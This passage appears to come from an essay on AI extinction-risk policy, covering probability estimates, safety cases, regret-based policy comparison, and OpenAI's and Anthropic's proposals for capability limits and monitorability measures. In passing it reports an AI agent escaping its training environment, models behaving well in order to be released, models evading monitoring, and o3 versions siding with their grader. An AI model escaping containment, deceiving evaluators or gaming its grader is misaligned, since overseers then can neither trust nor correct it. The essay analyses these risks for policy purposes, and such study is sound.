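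Experts also give different estimates, and sometimes the same expert gives more than one. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes two figures from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and a risk of more than 50 per cent with no date. Hinton's figures could both be true, but a government would get very different advice depending on which it heard.

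The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate from the laws of motion whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, which looks more precise than it is when expressed as a number. Nobody can check how good they are at this kind of forecast, because a record of predicting elections may be a poor guide to how well someone predicts unprecedented events. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with excellent forecasting records.

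Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. In the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen similarly complained that people who worry about AI are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a very uncertain risk.

This is a good case against a law that bans a system if a panel puts the risk above 10 per cent. It is a weaker case against acting at all, because doing nothing also relies on a judgement that the risk is low enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor propose looking for policies that make sense whether the true probability is high or low.

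A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* can be written without estimating a probability, but it requires an assumption about what the AI wants. That makes it more useful for testing whether a government is prepared for one kind of crisis than for estimating how likely a crisis is.

### Making the developer prove that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator has to make the argument and may not start until a regulator accepts it. Britain introduced this rule for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Under such a rule, a developer could not release an AI that nobody can prove safe or dangerous, whereas the developer could release it if critics had to prove it dangerous.

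In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main kinds of argument an AI developer could make that its system is safe, which require very different knowledge of the system. The developer might show that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, which takes only good tests of its abilities. If it is capable, the developer might show that monitoring and other controls would stop it. That requires some idea of how well it could evade them. If it could get past the controls, the developer would have to show that it wouldn't try to, which requires knowing its goals. The developer could also ask another AI to vouch for the system, but would then have to make a safety case for that AI.

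For a superintelligence, the first argument isn't available and the second is doubtful, so developers would have to rely mostly on the third, for which they have the least evidence. If regulators took safety cases seriously, they would have to block the release of a superintelligence until people could find out much more about the goals of such systems.

A safety case may also have a flaw that nobody notices. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for more than thirty years. AI companies would also be tempted to assume a system is safe because of its record, and a good record is even less reassuring when the system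 might be behaving well in order to be released.

Cowen said on EconTalk that the worriers needed to make a more convincing case. Ignorance alone doesn't determine which side should bear the burden of proof. A better guide is which mistake would be easier to correct. Nobody can undo an extinction, but a company that waits a year unnecessarily can usually release its system afterwards.

### Choosing a policy without a probability

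Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method for problems such as climate change, in which experts can't agree on a model. They test each policy against many models and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. One way to compare policies is by regret, meaning how much worse a policy does in a given model than the best policy for that model.

The losses below are invented, with 100 as the worst:

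| Policy | Ordinary safeguards are enough | Some systems are dangerous, and tests catch them | Some systems are dangerous, and tests miss them | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Release only after tests | 5 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Long ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If tests miss dangerous systems, for example, the best policy is a ban, with a loss of 40. Releasing systems after tests would have a loss of 90, so its regret is 50. A cautious analyst would choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is the ban.

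But if the analyst thought that tests would always catch dangerous systems and left out the model in which they don't, the largest regret from testing would fall to 5, and testing would easily rank first. Or the analyst might keep all three models and add a fourth, in which a ban stops AI from preventing some other disaster. If the losses in that model are 0 with no limits, 20 with tests and 100 with a ban, the ban's largest regret rises to 100 and testing again ranks first. The method doesn't use probabilities, but its answer still depends on which models people think are worth including.

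In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor model AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species with its own aims. They argue that if AI turns out to be such a technology, drastic measures to control a superintelligence could make things much worse. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power in their hands.

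Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its abilities will. They want many kinds of defence besides alignment, and call resilience the most neglected.

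People can work on resilience without understanding the AI. A company that checks who is ordering dangerous DNA can stop a terrorist, a careless student or an AI, whatever their reasons. But defenders have to know what to protect. A superintelligence might find a weakness that nobody had thought of, so resilience would probably help more against the first AIs capable of serious harm than against one far beyond human ability.

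### Limits on how far AI may surpass people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave inscrutability as a reason for limiting AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even with perfect alignment "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people themselves become more capable, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

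*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a proposal to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't assume that people can never control things they don't understand, since sometimes they can. If monitoring gets less reliable as the gap between AI and human intelligence widens, developers have a reason to stop widening it until they can monitor models reliably again.

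That limit might already matter. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's Astra model alarming. That month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment.

The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair as the proposal stands, but someone could add specific limits and inspections to it.

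OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. The training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so both fall as the model improves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure of capability.

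Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. A Japanese news page, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of his examples, with scores from an index of overall ability:

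| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Companies could also change a model's loss by adjusting how they train or test it. If regulators limited only loss, companies would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Højmark and colleagues' experiments give some support to this worry, since later versions of o3 in one run of reinforcement learning sided more with their grader.

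Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Faisal. A more basic problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts, not how well people understand it. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one writes out its reasoning honestly. A limit based on understanding therefore needs a second measure. oaoage lists three things that Anthropic wants to track: a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest of these to what people need to know about a system they can't fully understand.

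Some rules already require a limited kind of understanding. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, so that users can interpret their output and understand their abilities and limits. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind proposed to monitor models' written reasoning automatically once the models could plan well enough to undermine human control, and accepted that it might need other measures for models whose reasoning people could no longer monitor. Neither rule requires a developer to explain how a model works inside. This is sensible because no developer of a leading model could do so, and people may not need a full explanation to catch a model misbehaving.

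### Which precautions make sense?

If a superintelligence is only partly inscrutable, people can justify precautions by what they do know. For example, training can produce unintended motives, some tests can find deliberately planted ones, and systems with very different goals would probably seek similar means. These are reasons to test systems before giving them more power, to keep monitoring them afterwards, and to guard the money, computing power and laboratories that an AI would need for many plans. These precautions would help against many possible goals, and would be a fairly small burden if the AI turned out to be harmless.

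People also have reason to fund research that would reduce their uncertainty, such as interpretability and tests that deceptive systems usually fail. In the table of regrets, whether a ban is better than testing depends on whether tests miss dangerous systems. Researchers can partly answer that by planting motives in systems and checking whether the tests detect them.

A long ban on more capable systems would mean giving up much more, so it needs a stronger justification. Someone who thinks the argument for doom is probably sound already has one. Others could support a conditional rule, under which developers stop making systems more capable when their tests and monitoring stop working. Altman and Brockman's first limit would be such a rule if it specified a number and had an independent inspector. Developers would have to be able to observe the condition before it was too late. For example,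 the rule could apply when their tests start to catch a smaller share of the models deliberately built to deceive them.

None of this reasoning would work if a superintelligence were totally inscrutable. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar problem. They ask whether their argument would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world. They answer that because nobody knows how dropping the pencil could destroy the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

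The same would be true of every precaution against a totally inscrutable machine. Monitoring might restrain it or provoke it, and a shutdown might save everyone or serve the machine's plans. An analyst who knew nothing about the machine couldn't say which outcome was more likely, and so couldn't rank monitoring above leaving it alone.

Someone could still argue against building such a machine because people know roughly what the world is like without one and would rather not gamble on something completely unknown. That preference is reasonable, although Cowen would object that the world without one is changing unpredictably too. But the preference could guide people only until someone built the machine. They would then have to decide whether to unplug it, with no grounds for thinking either choice was safer.
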